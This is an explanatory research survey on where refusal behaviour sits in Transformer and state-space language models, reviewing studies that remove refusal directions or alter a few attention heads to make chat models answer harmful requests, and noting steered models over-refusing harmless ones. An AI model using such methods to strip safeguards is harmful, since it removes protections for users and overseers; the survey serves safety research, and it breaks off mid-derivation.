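# Do the safety-critical components of language models move when Transformers give way to state-space models?

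## The question, and how the two architectures store and route information

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Developers train most chat models to refuse some requests, such as a request for working bomb instructions, and researchers have tried to find the parts of the network that produce this refusal. Most language models have used the Transformer architecture since Google researchers introduced it in 2017. In Transformers, researchers have traced part of the refusal to a direction in the model's internal activations and to particular attention heads, which are small units that draw information from earlier text. State-space models (SSMs) have no attention heads of that kind. An SSM processes a text in order and updates a fixed-size memory as it goes. If a few attention heads help a Transformer refuse, which parts of an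 SSM do the same job?

Most tools for inspecting and hardening language models were developed on Transformers, but several large open models now have far more SSM-type layers than attention layers. In those models, a defence that protects a handful of attention heads may protect the wrong components. A safety-critical component is a part of a model whose removal or alteration changes whether the model refuses harmful requests. This definition is narrow, since a model could refuse every harmful request and still deceive its users, but nearly all the experiments measure refusal.

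### Tokens, attention and the key-value cache

A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of up to several thousand numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. A layer does not overwrite the vector. It computes an update and adds it:

r_{l+1} = r_l + f_l(r_l)

Here r_l is the vector that enters layer l, and f_l is what that layer computes. The running sum is the residual stream, and every later layer reads from it. A layer's output just before the addition is a write site, where a researcher can see what that layer contributes before it mixes with the rest of the stream.

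The Gradient's *Mamba Explained* divides a model's work into communication between tokens and computation within a token. In a Transformer, attention handles the communication, and small feed-forward networks (MLPs) transform each token's vector by itself. An attention layer has many heads side by side. For each token, a head computes three vectors: a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query with the keys of that token and all earlier ones, converts the scores into positive weights that add up to one (the softmax function), and outputs the average of the values under those weights. For a whole sequence, Dao and Gu (2024), in *Transformers are SSMs*, write this as

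Y = softmax(QKᵀ) · V

with one row of Q, K and V per token. Working language models also scale the scores and hide later tokens from earlier ones.

During generation, a Transformer stores the keys and values of all past tokens in a key-value cache to avoid recomputing them. The cache grows with the text. In *Mamba*, Gu and Dao (2023) describe attention as both effective and inefficient because it does not compress its context at all. If token 40 names a poison, its keys and values are still in the cache at token 4,000, so a researcher can measure the weight that a given attention head places on that token, delete its cache entry, or disable the head and observe the effect.

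### The selective SSM

Mamba, the architecture that Gu and Dao introduced in that paper, has no such cache. It keeps a recurrent state, which each new token updates. For a single channel, meaning one coordinate of the layer's internal vector, the update and the output are

h_t = exp(Δ_t A) h_{t−1} + Δ_t B_t x_t

y_t = C_t h_t + D x_t

The input x_t and the output y_t are single numbers at token t, and the state h_t is a short list of numbers. The other symbols do the following:

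- A sets how fast the state fades. Its entries are negative, so exp(Δ_t A) lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks whatever the state held before.
- B_t sets how the new input spreads over the numbers in the state.
- C_t sets how those numbers combine into the output.
- D passes part of the current input straight to the output, past the state.
- Δ_t, the step size, sets the balance between old and new. It is always positive, and it appears in both terms of the update.

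Suppose the state is a single number and A = −1. A step size Δ of 0.1 keeps about 90 per cent of the old state and gives the new input a weight of 0.1, while a step size of 3 keeps about 5 per cent and gives the new input a weight of 3. After ten tokens in a row at 0.1, about 37 per cent of the original state remains. A model can therefore carry information across a long stretch of text by assigning small steps to the tokens in between, and it can erase nearly all of the old state with one large step.

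Mamba is called "selective" because it computes Δ, B and C from each token, whereas earlier SSMs applied the same values to every token. (The Gradient describes A and D as varying too, but in Gu and Dao's algorithm only Δ, B and C depend on the input.) Gu and Dao kept A fixed because it acts only through the product ΔA, so a varying Δ already makes the fading depend on the text. They guessed that a varying A would perform about the same, and Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026) later found this to be true of their successor model in *Mamba-3*.

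The original paper gives a more complicated formula for the write term than the one used here. According to Lahoti and colleagues, the released code for both Mamba-1 and Mamba-2 computes the simpler Δ_t B_t x_t, which had no theoretical justification until their own derivation. The simpler form is the relevant one because experiments on trained models run the released code.

A Transformer keeps a record of every token and selects among them at recall, whereas Mamba selects what to write into its state as each token arrives. Anything Mamba writes must then survive every later update. By token 4,000, the state may hold only a trace of token 40, or none at all, and there is no separate record to look up. How much the state can hold is a mathematical question that also has consequences for refusal.

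Mamba keeps the residual stream. Gu and Dao build it by repeating one kind of block, which combines the SSM with the gated processing of an MLP and a short convolution over neighbouring tokens. The blocks are connected by the same additions as in a Transformer. A method that only reads from or writes to the residual stream can therefore run on Mamba with little change, but experiments are needed to tell whether it gives the same results there. A method that relies on attention heads cannot be used on Mamba, which has none.

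### Mamba-2, RWKV, Gated DeltaNet and hybrids

In the original Mamba, now usually called Mamba-1, every channel has its own fading rates. Mamba-2, which Dao and Gu introduced in 2024, groups channels into heads, typically of 64 or 128 channels, and the channels in each head share one fading rate. This makes training faster but the model somewhat less flexible. Dao and Gu also show that C, B and the input x act like the query, key and value in a simplified form of attention without the softmax.

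The word "head", borrowed from attention, can be confusing because it refers to different components in the two architectures. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) lists 256 Mamba heads and 64 attention query heads in the same model. A Mamba head has no cache and no softmax weights over past tokens, so removing one is a different intervention from removing an attention head, despite any algebraic similarity between the two. Mamba-3 (March 2026) keeps the general scheme but adds a contribution from the previous token's input to each update and allows complex numbers in the state.

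Two other recurrent designs matter here. RWKV is a recurrent network for language that started from an approximation of attention. Gu and Dao describe the 2023 version's core mechanism as the ratio of two SSMs whose dynamics do not vary with the text. Gated DeltaNet, which *Unlocking Feature Learning in Gated Delta Networks at Scale* (2026) classes as a variant of the linear Transformer based on Mamba-2, keeps a matrix S as its state and updates it by

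S_t = α_t (I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ) S_{t−1} + β_t k_t v_tᵀ

where k_t and v_t are a key and a value, as in attention, and α_t and β_t are numbers between 0 and 1 that depend on the token. The Qwen Team, Alibaba's model developers, takes the update apart in *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026). First the whole state fades by the factor α_t. Then the layer looks up the value that the state already associates with k_t, and writes in the difference between that value and v_t, scaled by β_t. A repeated key thus revises an old entry instead of piling a second one on top. Mamba's fading has no such aim: it weakens old content without regard to which key that content belongs to.

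Hybrid models combine attention with recurrent layers. Lee, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing Mamba-Transformer Hybrids for Memory Recall and Language Modeling*, list four choices on which hybrids differ: the type of recurrent layer, the ratio of recurrent to attention layers, whether attention covers the whole text or a sliding window, and how the two parts connect. The last choice matters most for tracing refusal. A sequential hybrid stacks the two kinds of layer. Zamba2-1.2B, one of the models in *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025), has 37 Mamba-2 layers and 6 attention layers. A parallel hybrid runs both inside every layer, so that the residual stream receives a sum of the form

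r_{l+1} = r_l + f_attn(r_l) + f_ssm(r_l)

or an average, as in Hymba-1.5B, which has 25 attention heads and one Mamba head in each of its 32 layers. In a sequential hybrid it makes sense to ask which layer does a job. In a parallel one, both paths sit at the same depth, and only an intervention on one of them can tell them apart.

### Which models use these designs

Attention-free language models exist at useful sizes. *Mambalaya* (2026), a paper on running Mamba faster on hardware, cites Falcon Mamba, which has 7 billion parameters, and Mistral's Codestral Mamba, a code generator built on Mamba-2. But hybrids are the usual form among the larger open releases of 2025 and 2026. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) describes a family of models made mostly of Mamba-2 and mixture-of-experts layers, with a few attention layers. A mixture-of-experts layer contains many small networks and runs only some of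 them for each token, so a model's total and active parameter counts differ. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) covers the smallest member of the family, and *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) covers the newest models. The Qwen hybrids combine Gated DeltaNet with attention. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) gives the make-up of a small Qwen3.5 model and a small Falcon-H1, and *Positions Are Not Facts* (2026), a paper on key-value caches and memory, gives that of Qwen3.8-27B.

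| Model | Parameters (active) | Recurrent part | Attention part | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 31.6B (3.2B) | Mamba-2, most sequence-mixing layers | a few layers | *Nemotron 3 Nano* |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 550B (55B) | Mamba, 256 heads | 64 query heads | *Nemotron 3 Ultra* |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super | 120B (12B) | Mamba | some layers | *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 0.75B | Gated DeltaNet, 18 of 24 layers | 6 of 24 layers | Borobia and colleagues |
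| Qwen3.8-27B | 27B | Gated DeltaNet, 48 of 64 layers | 16 of 64 layers | *Positions Are Not Facts* |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 125B (6B) | Gated DeltaNet, three layers in four | one layer in four | *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* |
| Falcon-H1-0.5B | 0.52B | Mamba-2, all 36 blocks | all 36 blocks, in parallel | Borobia and colleagues |

AI21's Jamba, from 2024, is an earlier hybrid of Mamba and attention, and IBM's Granite 4.0 line of 2025 includes hybrids too.

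According to the Qwen Team, hybrid models keep some attention because a fixed-size state has difficulty retrieving single tokens exactly, as attention can. The team also compared three 25-billion-parameter models that differed in their sequence-mixing layers. The Gated DeltaNet hybrid averaged 53.8 per cent over nine benchmarks, compared with 49.9 per cent for the pure Transformer, and scored higher on eight of them. The team notes that this comparison does not isolate which component causes each improvement, and none of the benchmarks measures refusal. Still, the results help to explain why developers choose hybrids. The largest open models therefore still have attention heads, though in fewer layers, and refusal could depend on those heads, on the recurrent layers, or on both.

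The developers of the leading closed models seldom publish their architectures, so outsiders cannot say whether findings about hybrids apply to those models. The evidence comes from open models. NVIDIA released the trained weights of its Nemotron 3 Ultra and 3.5 models, so researchers can experiment on them directly.

### How researchers look for refusal inside a model

Refusal training usually comes after the model has learned to predict text. Developers fine-tune the model on examples in which an assistant declines harmful requests, then often use reinforcement learning to reward declining those requests and answering harmless ones. NVIDIA, for example, included safety environments in the reinforcement learning of Nemotron 3 Ultra. This training doesn't specify where in the network refusal should end up. Models with different architectures usually also differ in their training data, so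 a difference between them may come from the data rather than the architecture.

Ablation means removing or neutralising a component or direction to see what behaviour depends on it. For refusal, the usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful prompts that the model answers instead of refusing, according to a judge. If the rate rises sharply when a component is ablated, refusal depended on that component, at least under those conditions. Because a model that produces gibberish also fails to refuse, researchers have to check that the ablated model still works otherwise.

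Steering adds a chosen direction to a model's activations while it runs. The best-known choice is the refusal direction, which is the average activation on harmful prompts minus the average on harmless ones. If adding it makes a model decline a harmless request, such as one for a cake recipe, then the direction can cause refusal, which a correlation alone would not show.

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property, such as harmfulness, from activations. They often score it by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. A good score shows that the information is present and easy to extract, but not that the model uses it. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are more exploratory. They break activations into many features, few of them active at once, which people can then try to interpret.

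### Four things that "move" can mean

"Move" is a loose word for what happens to safety-critical components between architectures. In most comparisons, researchers train or download separate models rather than convert one model into another. The differences they find may reflect any of four changes, which can occur separately.

One way a component can move is into a different type of module. Work that attention heads do in a Transformer may be done by SSM layers, MLPs or short convolutions in another model. Ablation is the natural test, but what it removes can depend on the architecture. When Borobia and colleagues switch off a layer of the sequential Qwen hybrid, they also switch off that layer's MLP, whereas in the parallel Falcon-H1 they can zero one path and leave the MLP running. They therefore warn against comparing the size of the damage across the two models.

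Refusal may also depend on the same kind of module at a different depth, say in the first third of the network instead of the middle. A monitoring tool that reads a fixed layer would then read the wrong one, but switching it to the right layer would take little work. Because models differ in their number of layers, depths are only comparable as fractions of the total.

The direction in activation space can change as well. This change is hard to measure because separately trained networks have no common coordinates. The 500th number in one model's residual stream need not correspond to the 500th in another's, so comparing two raw refusal directions is uninformative. Researchers must either fit a map between the two spaces or compare something that does not depend on coordinates, such as which prompts lie close together. The change matters in practice because a defender who reuses an old vector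 will fail, although one who recomputes the direction from fresh prompts may never notice it.

The remaining possibility is a change of storage, from per-token records to a recurrent state. Information about a harmful request would then no longer sit in cache entries that one can inspect or delete one by one. *Positions Are Not Facts* reports a relevant experiment on Qwen3.8-27B, though it does not concern refusal. The researchers blocked access to chosen earlier tokens in the model's 16 attention layers and verified that those layers placed zero attention on them. The 48 Gated DeltaNet layers kept the states they had built while reading those tokens, and the paper states that the block does not remove information already in recurrent memory. If a safety test hid a harmful passage in this way and the model still refused, that result would not show that the refusal had nothing to do with the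 passage.

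## Removing attention heads and directions in Transformers

*On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2024) argues that refusal depends on a few attention heads. The team altered single heads in two chat models of 7 billion parameters, Llama-2-7b-chat and Vicuna-7b-v1.5, and counted how many harmful requests the models then answered. Llama-2-7b-chat has 1,024 heads, 32 in each of its 32 layers. The team estimated that disabling each head in turn and generating full answers would have taken about 850 hours on one GPU, so they first needed a faster way to rank the heads.

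### Ships and Sahara

Their ranking score, which they call Ships (for Safety Head ImPortant Score), compares the model's output probabilities for a harmful request with and without a given head:

Ships(q, h) = D_KL( p(q; θ) ‖ p(q; θ without h) )

Here q is the request, h the head, θ the model's parameters and p the probability distribution over the model's output. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. The score measures only the size of the change, so a head can score as high when removing it makes the model write nonsense as when removing it makes the model comply. Zhou and colleagues accept this because refusals of different harmful requests are much alike, so a model that departs from its usual refusal is probably shifting towards answering. They then checked the top-ranked heads by having the altered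 model write 128 tokens per request and judging the text.

Altering the top-scoring head for each request raised the attack success rate from 0.04 to 0.64 in Llama-2-7b-chat. A single head accounts for 0.006 per cent of the model's parameters. In Vicuna the rate rose from 0.27 to 0.55. It had less room to rise because unaltered Vicuna refused fewer of the requests.

A head that matters for one request may not matter for the next. To find heads that matter in general, the team ran a whole set of harmful requests, stacked the final-layer activations into a matrix, and used singular value decomposition to extract the few directions along which those activations mainly vary. They repeated this with a head altered and measured the angles between the old and new sets of directions. The dataset-level Ships score is the sum of those angles:

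Ships(Q, h) = φ_1 + φ_2 + … + φ_r

where Q is the set of requests and each φ is one angle. A large sum means that the model now represents harmful requests differently.

The search algorithm, Sahara, uses this score to build a group of heads. Starting with an empty group, it tries adding each head in the model, keeps the one that gives the highest score, and repeats, usually up to five heads. Removing three heads, which hold 0.018 per cent of the parameters, raised attack success on Llama-2-7b-chat to 0.72. Earlier methods had reached between 0.58 and 0.73 by changing 3 to 5 per cent of the parameters. With more than three heads removed, the rate fell again because the model began to write nonsense, which the judge counted as a failed attack.

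The team also altered all 1,024 heads one at a time. Most alterations had almost no effect, and the largest effect came from altering head 26 in layer 2. Scores on five standard tests of reading and common sense fell only a little after the alteration, so the damage was fairly specific to refusal.

### Flattening a head's attention and shrinking its output

These results all come from one way of altering a head. The team also tried another, with much weaker effects.

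In what Zhou and colleagues call undifferentiated attention, a researcher multiplies a head's query or key matrix by a tiny number. All the head's attention scores then approach zero, so its attention weights become nearly equal. The twentieth token of a prompt, for example, gives about 5 per cent of its attention to each of the first 20 tokens, including itself. The head still writes to the residual stream at ordinary strength, but its output is a nearly uniform average over those tokens. Their other method multiplies the value matrix by the tiny number instead, which leaves the attention pattern unchanged and shrinks the head's output to almost nothing.

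The table gives the average rise in attack success on Llama-2-7b-chat over groups of one to five heads, for two sets of harmful requests.

| How the team chose the heads | Alteration | Malicious Instruct | JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| For the whole dataset | Flattened attention | +0.68 | +0.63 |
| For the whole dataset | Shrunken output | +0.02 | 0.00 |
| For each request | Flattened attention | +0.46 | +0.50 |
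| For each request | Shrunken output | +0.22 | +0.30 |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that a safety head picks out the tokens that make a request harmful, and that an averaged pattern misses them. That may be right, but the figures also fit another explanation. Shrinking a head's output removes its contribution, and the layers above may still work without it. Flattening replaces the contribution with a misleading one, which those layers cannot distinguish from a correct one. If so, the rise to 0.64 shows how badly a corrupted signal can disrupt refusal, and it overstates how much the model needed the head.

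Under the definition used so far, a head counts as safety-critical in either case, since the definition covers alteration as well as removal. The distinction matters a lot for a change of architecture, because what Mamba must supply in place of attention heads depends on what the Transformer loses without them. According to the table, it loses almost nothing without the dataset-level heads. However, the two methods produced top-ten lists with very little overlap, so the table may be comparing different heads as well as different alterations.

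Llama-2-7b-chat and Vicuna, by contrast, shared many of their top-ten heads under either method. Both are fine-tuned from the same base model, Llama-2-7b, and the team infers that pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, largely determines which heads matter for safety. They supported this by loading the base model's attention weights into the aligned chat model and changing nothing else. The resulting model refused harmful requests almost as reliably as before, so refusal training had little need to change the attention weights. Because the two models share their pretraining, they provide closer to one independent piece of evidence than two.

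### One refusal direction or several

Four months earlier, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, had studied refusal without singling out any component. They worked on 13 open chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3 families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they used 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions to compute a candidate refusal direction at every layer and each template token after the user's instruction. They kept the candidate that worked best on separate validation prompts, meaning that removing it suppressed refusal, adding it caused refusal, and the model otherwise changed little.

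To ablate a direction they subtracted from each activation x its component along that direction:

x′ = x − r̂ (r̂ᵀ x)

where r̂ is the refusal direction scaled to length one. They did this at every layer and every token, so that the model could never represent the direction. All 13 models had refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions, and with the direction gone their refusal rates dropped steeply. Adding the direction at a single layer had the opposite effect on 100 harmless instructions. One Gemma model, asked for three health benefits of yoga, declined on the ground that the information could be dangerous.

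Editing every matrix that writes to the residual stream so that none can write along r̂ makes the same ablation permanent. After this edit, the largest model of each family scored within 1.5 points of its original results on three tests of knowledge and reasoning, but truthfulness scores fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points.

The result shows that refusal passes through a particular channel. It doesn't identify either attention layers or MLPs as the source, because those matrices belong to both, and to the token embedding. The method needs only a residual stream, which Mamba also has.

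In the edited Llama-2 7B, attack success on a standard benchmark was 79.9 per cent without a system prompt (the standing instructions that precede the user's message) but only 22.6 per cent with the default one, which tells the model to avoid harmful content. Arditi and colleagues suspect that the edit disables the trained refusal but leaves the model able to follow a written instruction to refuse, so a model can decline a harmful request in more than one way.

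The other qualification is that different kinds of refusal can have different directions. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) reports separate directions in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B for eleven categories of refusal and non-compliance, ranging from hate speech and help with crimes to requests that lack necessary information and requests that treat the model as a person. The cosine similarity between two directions, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular, was typically between 0.4 and 0.6. The directions for hate speech and crime were nearly identical (0.92), and those for incomplete requests and wrongly refused harmless requests were almost perpendicular (−0.06).

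Even so, stronger steering along any of the eleven directions made the models refuse more harmful requests and more harmless ones, with about the same trade-off between the two. The choice of direction mainly changed how the models refused. One direction produced moral objections, for example, and another produced confusion about what the user wanted. A sparse autoencoder analysis found that the categories share a core of refusal features and differ in a long tail of specialised ones, which may explain why the directions had such similar effects.

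A single direction can therefore control refusal, but it doesn't fully describe it. Removing directions also had less consistent effects than steering with them. Ablating a safety direction suppressed most refusals in Gemma but had little effect in Llama, which Joad and colleagues take as a sign of redundant paths. Their procedure may have contributed to this difference, because they read each direction at a fixed middle layer and a fixed token, whereas Arditi and colleagues searched all layers for the most effective one.

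### Attention or MLPs

In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) used model weights to study which of the two kinds of module writes more along the refusal direction. They took two pairs of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The models in each pair had the same architecture, but one had received safety training that the other lacked. They copied selected weights from the safety-trained model into its partner and tested the hybrid on prompts that the safety-trained model refused and its partner answered.

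In the pair they tested most, copying all the MLP weights produced 61 refusals on 100 harmful prompts, and copying all the attention weights produced 8. The MLP transplant also produced 33 refusals on 100 harmless prompts, compared with 2 for the attention transplant. Across both pairs and three smaller prompt sets, the MLP transplant always recovered at least 2.7 times as many refusals as the attention transplant.

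Zong and colleagues also copied the MLPs in blocks of four layers. In a search that added the most useful block first, that block was always layers 8 to 11, about a quarter to two-fifths of the way through these networks. Alone, however, it recovered only 13 refusals out of 100 in one pair and at most 2 out of 30 in the other. The blocks' effects were also not additive, since six blocks gave 64 refusals and adding the seventh lowered the total to 61. MLPs also contain most of the parameters in models of this kind, so the MLP transplant changed far more of the network than the attention transplant did.

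This result fits the weight swap by Zhou and colleagues better than one might expect. They put the base model's attention weights into an aligned model, and it still refused. Zong and colleagues put aligned attention weights into an unaligned model, and little refusal appeared. Both experiments indicate that most of the effect of safety training is stored outside the attention weights. Attention may still matter when the model runs, because a head can be necessary for refusal even with the weights it had before safety training. Zong and colleagues acknowledge that their method locates where refusal is stored but does not show how the model computes it.

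Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, studied the computation in 18 pairs of base and instruction-tuned models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 1 to 27 billion parameters. They separated two quantities. One is how well a probe can tell harmful from harmless prompts by reading a module's output. The other is how much that output pushes the model towards refusing. For the second, they converted the residual stream at each depth into scores z for possible next tokens and computed

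refusal evidence = log Σ exp(z_refusal) − log Σ exp(z_compliance)

with the sums running over a list of tokens typical of refusals and a list typical of compliance. A module's refusal writing is the refusal evidence just after its update minus the evidence just before. The team averaged this over harmful prompts and subtracted the average over harmless ones, so that a module which pushes every prompt towards refusal earns no credit.

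Probes detected harmfulness better from attention outputs than from MLP outputs in all 36 models, especially in early layers. MLPs contributed more to refusal than attention did in all 18 instruction-tuned models. Tuning increased the MLPs' contribution in every pair of base and tuned models but did not systematically improve the probes. The base models could already distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, and tuning taught them to refuse the harmful ones.

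The measurements so far are correlational, but the team also altered early attention outputs, which shifted the refusal evidence at the end of the network. Restoring the later MLP updates to their original values cancelled much more of this shift than restoring the later attention updates did. Some of the information that attention gathers therefore reaches the output through MLPs.

*From Detection to Refusal* (2026) finds a route from attention heads that detect harm to heads that write along the refusal direction. The researchers swapped only the detection heads' output between harmful and neutral prompts, and the refusal heads responded in five of six models. Placing neutral output in a harmful run closed 19.5 to 34.6 per cent of the gap between the two runs, and placing harmful output in a neutral run closed 39.4 to 70.6 per cent. These shares are sizeable but leave room for other routes.

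Evidence from training history supports the distinction between recognising harm and refusing. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) followed OLMo-3, a 7-billion-parameter model, using checkpoints published from throughout its training. The direction that separates refused from accepted requests in the finished model had a cosine similarity of 0.155 with its counterpart in the base model. Unrelated directions would seldom exceed 0.07, so a weak precursor existed in the base model, but most of the direction formed during post-training.

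The two accounts of the MLPs differ on which layers matter. In Weng and colleagues' models, the final quarter of the network supplied a median of 64 per cent of the MLPs' positive contribution to refusal after tuning, up from 23 per cent before. Zong and colleagues point to layers 8 to 11. The difference may come partly from the methods. Weng and colleagues read every layer through the model's final output matrix, which tends to miss early contributions that later layers still have to convert into words, whereas a weight transplant would detect them.

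### Heads that suppress refusal

Attention heads can also work against refusal. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, studied reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. They trained a probe to predict refusal from the model's activations and applied it at each token. In poorly aligned models, the predicted probability of refusal rose during the reasoning to a plateau as high as in well-aligned models, then collapsed over the last few tokens, where a fixed template closes the reasoning. The poorly aligned models' activations apparently encoded that the request was harmful, but something at the end stopped this from leading to refusal.

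The researchers then passed each head's contribution at that point through the probe. A small number of heads, mostly in deeper layers, contributed strongly against refusal. When they set the output of the top 3 per cent of heads to zero (about 31 heads in a model with 1,024), attack success fell below 10 per cent. Two of the unaltered models had answered about 31 and 32 per cent of JailbreakBench requests.

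*When Thinking Backfires* (2025) describes attention heads, also in reasoning models, that have the opposite effect and appear to support refusal. They attend strongly to the empty reasoning section that appears when the user has switched reasoning off. Most of the influential ones are in lower layers. The evidence for their effect comes from interventions judged by probe scores.

Suppression heads make safety-critical components harder to count, because disabling a random mixture of heads could remove both heads that support refusal and heads that suppress it, with little net effect. They also make a failure to refuse harder to interpret. A hybrid model that answers a harmful request may have lost the component that recognises harm, or it may have kept that component and gained another that overrides it.

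### Training refusal into more heads

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, treat the concentration of refusal in a few heads as a weakness to repair. They scored each head by how far its output extends along the refusal direction:

s_h = |O_h · r| / ‖r‖

where O_h is the head's output at the last token and r the refusal direction. They then masked the highest-scoring heads in Llama-2, Llama-3, Qwen and Qwen2 chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Masking around 50 heads substantially increased the share of harmful answers to 50 test prompts.

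Fifty heads is about 5 per cent of the total in a model with 1,024, so this finding is quite different from that of a single decisive head. In Llama-2, the heads that ranked highest for every prompt included heads 0 and 1 of layer 12 and heads 0 and 30 of layer 16, far from the layer 2 head that Zhou and colleagues singled out. But the scores measure different things. A head in layer 2 could matter greatly by passing information to later layers while writing almost nothing along the refusal direction. Huang and colleagues also take the absolute value, so a head that pushes hard against refusal scores as high as one that pushes equally hard for it.

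Their remedy is a form of dropout, a standard technique that disables random parts of a network during training so that it cannot rely on any one of them. Each training pass switches off a random selection of attention heads and scales up the rest to keep the average signal the same. All heads work normally after training. In models trained this way, masking the top-ranked heads did less damage, and several known attacks succeeded less often, while general usefulness held up. Training can evidently spread refusal over more heads, so its concentration in ordinary models reflects how developers trained them at least as much as anything inherent in attention.

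### Why the head experiments disagree

Other interventions on heads have had little effect on refusals. Srivastava and Panda (2026), in *Attention Is Where You Attack*, report that refusals barely changed when they zeroed up to 20 heads they had identified as safety-critical by a criterion other than Ships. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026), replacing one head's output at the final token reversed at most 3 of 49 refusals of harmless requests and none of 10 refusals of harmful ones.

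The type of ablation explains much of the conflict. The large single-head effects come from flattening attention, while most of the weak results come from deleting or replacing outputs. Zhou and colleagues had already seen that gap within one model, where shrinking the output of dataset-level heads did almost nothing. A null result from zeroing heads in a different model is therefore unsurprising and does not contradict their headline figure. It does weaken the conclusion many readers would draw from that figure, that the model cannot refuse without the head. Researchers could settle the point by flattening and zeroing the same heads in the same recent model. The explanation is incomplete, however, because shrinking the outputs of heads chosen for each request did raise attack success by 0.22 to 0.30.

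Redundancy would explain why the number of heads matters. If several heads carry the same information, losing one changes little and losing 50 changes a lot. Later layers also partly compensate for a missing earlier contribution, which Yin and colleagues list among the limits of their ablations. A faulty contribution is harder to compensate for than a missing one, so redundancy is also compatible with the large effect of flattening. Llama-3 still wrote fluent, detailed answers after losing 50 heads, which counts against general damage as the explanation for the 50-head result. General damage does appear when more heads are masked. With 200 masked, 46 per cent of Qwen's replies were vague statements that it had not understood the request.

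The age of the models explains less. Llama-2 and Vicuna date from 2023, and newer models may have received refusal training that spreads the behaviour more widely or puts it in other modules. But Huang and colleagues obtained broadly similar results on Llama-2 and the newer Llama-3 and Qwen2, and heads still affect refusal in the reasoning models of 2025. The training method is a better candidate. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) traces refusal under different post-training methods and examines whether the causally important parts are MLPs or heads.

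### How firm the head claim is

Several kinds of intervention in several model families provide good evidence that attention heads take part in refusal. The evidence that a single head, or a group of three, is indispensable is weak because it comes mainly from one base model and one kind of alteration, and even within that model a different scoring method identifies different heads. The refusal direction is better supported. It held in 13 models across a forty-fold range of sizes, and its critics have extended the finding more than they have undermined it.

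There may therefore be no small set of heads that an SSM has to replace. On the account that best fits the evidence, a Transformer gathers signs of harm from earlier tokens, mostly through attention, and turns them into a refusal, mostly through MLPs. These two jobs need not move together. An SSM has to gather the signs through its recurrent state, but in a hybrid with MLPs, the second job could stay in the MLPs. The original Mamba merges sequence mixing and MLP-style processing in a single block, so the two jobs would be harder to tell apart there.

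## What the mathematics predicts

To refuse a harmful request, an SSM must carry information about the harm from the tokens that contain it to the token where the answer begins. An SSM has no attention weights, but its update rule implies something similar, so part of the comparison with Transformers can be done algebraically.

### Each output as a weighted sum of earlier inputs

Take one channel of a Mamba layer, start with an empty state, and apply the update three times:

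h_1 = Δ_1 B_1 x_1

h_2 = exp(Δ_2 A) Δ_1 B_1 x_1 + Δ_2 B_2 x_2

h_3 = exp(Δ_3 A) exp(Δ_2 A) Δ_1 B_1 x_1 + exp(Δ_3 A) Δ_2 B_2 x_2 + Δ_3 B_3 x_3

Each new token multiplies everything already in the state by another fading factor and adds one new term. Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, carried this expansion through to the output. Leaving aside the shortcut D x_t, the result is

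y_t = α_{t,1} x_1 + α_{t,2} x_2 + … + α_{t,t} x_t

α_{t,s} = C_t · [exp(Δ_{s+1} A) × … × exp(Δ_t A)] · Δ_s B_s

The output at token t is a weighted sum of the inputs up to that point, as in an attention head. Ali and colleagues call the full table of weights α a hidden attention matrix. In their reading, C_t acts as a query and Δ_s B_s as a key, and the product between them controls how much of token s remains at token t.

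An attention head can give a token no weight at first and nearly all the weight much later. In Mamba, the product of decay factors that scales a token's contribution to the state can only shrink as more tokens arrive. C_t may still read out a part of the state that it gave no weight earlier, but only what remains of it.

Small differences in the fading rate greatly affect how much of a token's contribution remains. If each step keeps 0.9 of the state, a token has about 0.005 of its original weight after 50 steps. At 0.99 per step, it has about 0.61. A harmful phrase followed by 50 innocuous tokens could therefore be almost gone or mostly intact. Keeping half of a token's contribution over 4,000 steps requires retaining about 0.99983 per step, which tiny step sizes (Δ) allow. The numbers in one channel's state can also fade at different rates, so a token may vanish from some and persist in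 others. One of the direct tests of refusal freezes Δ, which bears on whether refusal needs control over the fading rate.

The hidden matrices are not a simple replacement for attention heads. Falcon Mamba has 64 layers of 8,192 channels each (Zuo, Velikanov and colleagues, *Falcon Mamba*, 2024). With one matrix per channel, it has 524,288 matrices, compared with 1,024 heads in Llama-2-7b-chat. The matrices within a layer share B and C and differ only through A and Δ, so they overlap a good deal, and searching for a single decisive matrix would probably be less rewarding than searching for a single head. The matrices also omit the short convolution and the gating in each Mamba block. Each matrix holds for only one input, because changing a token also changes the Δ, B and C that the model computes from it.

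### Mamba-2 as attention without the softmax

Because each Mamba-2 head has only one fading rate, the product in the middle is a single number, and one can move it to the front:

α_{t,s} = (a_{s+1} × … × a_t) · (C_t · B_s)

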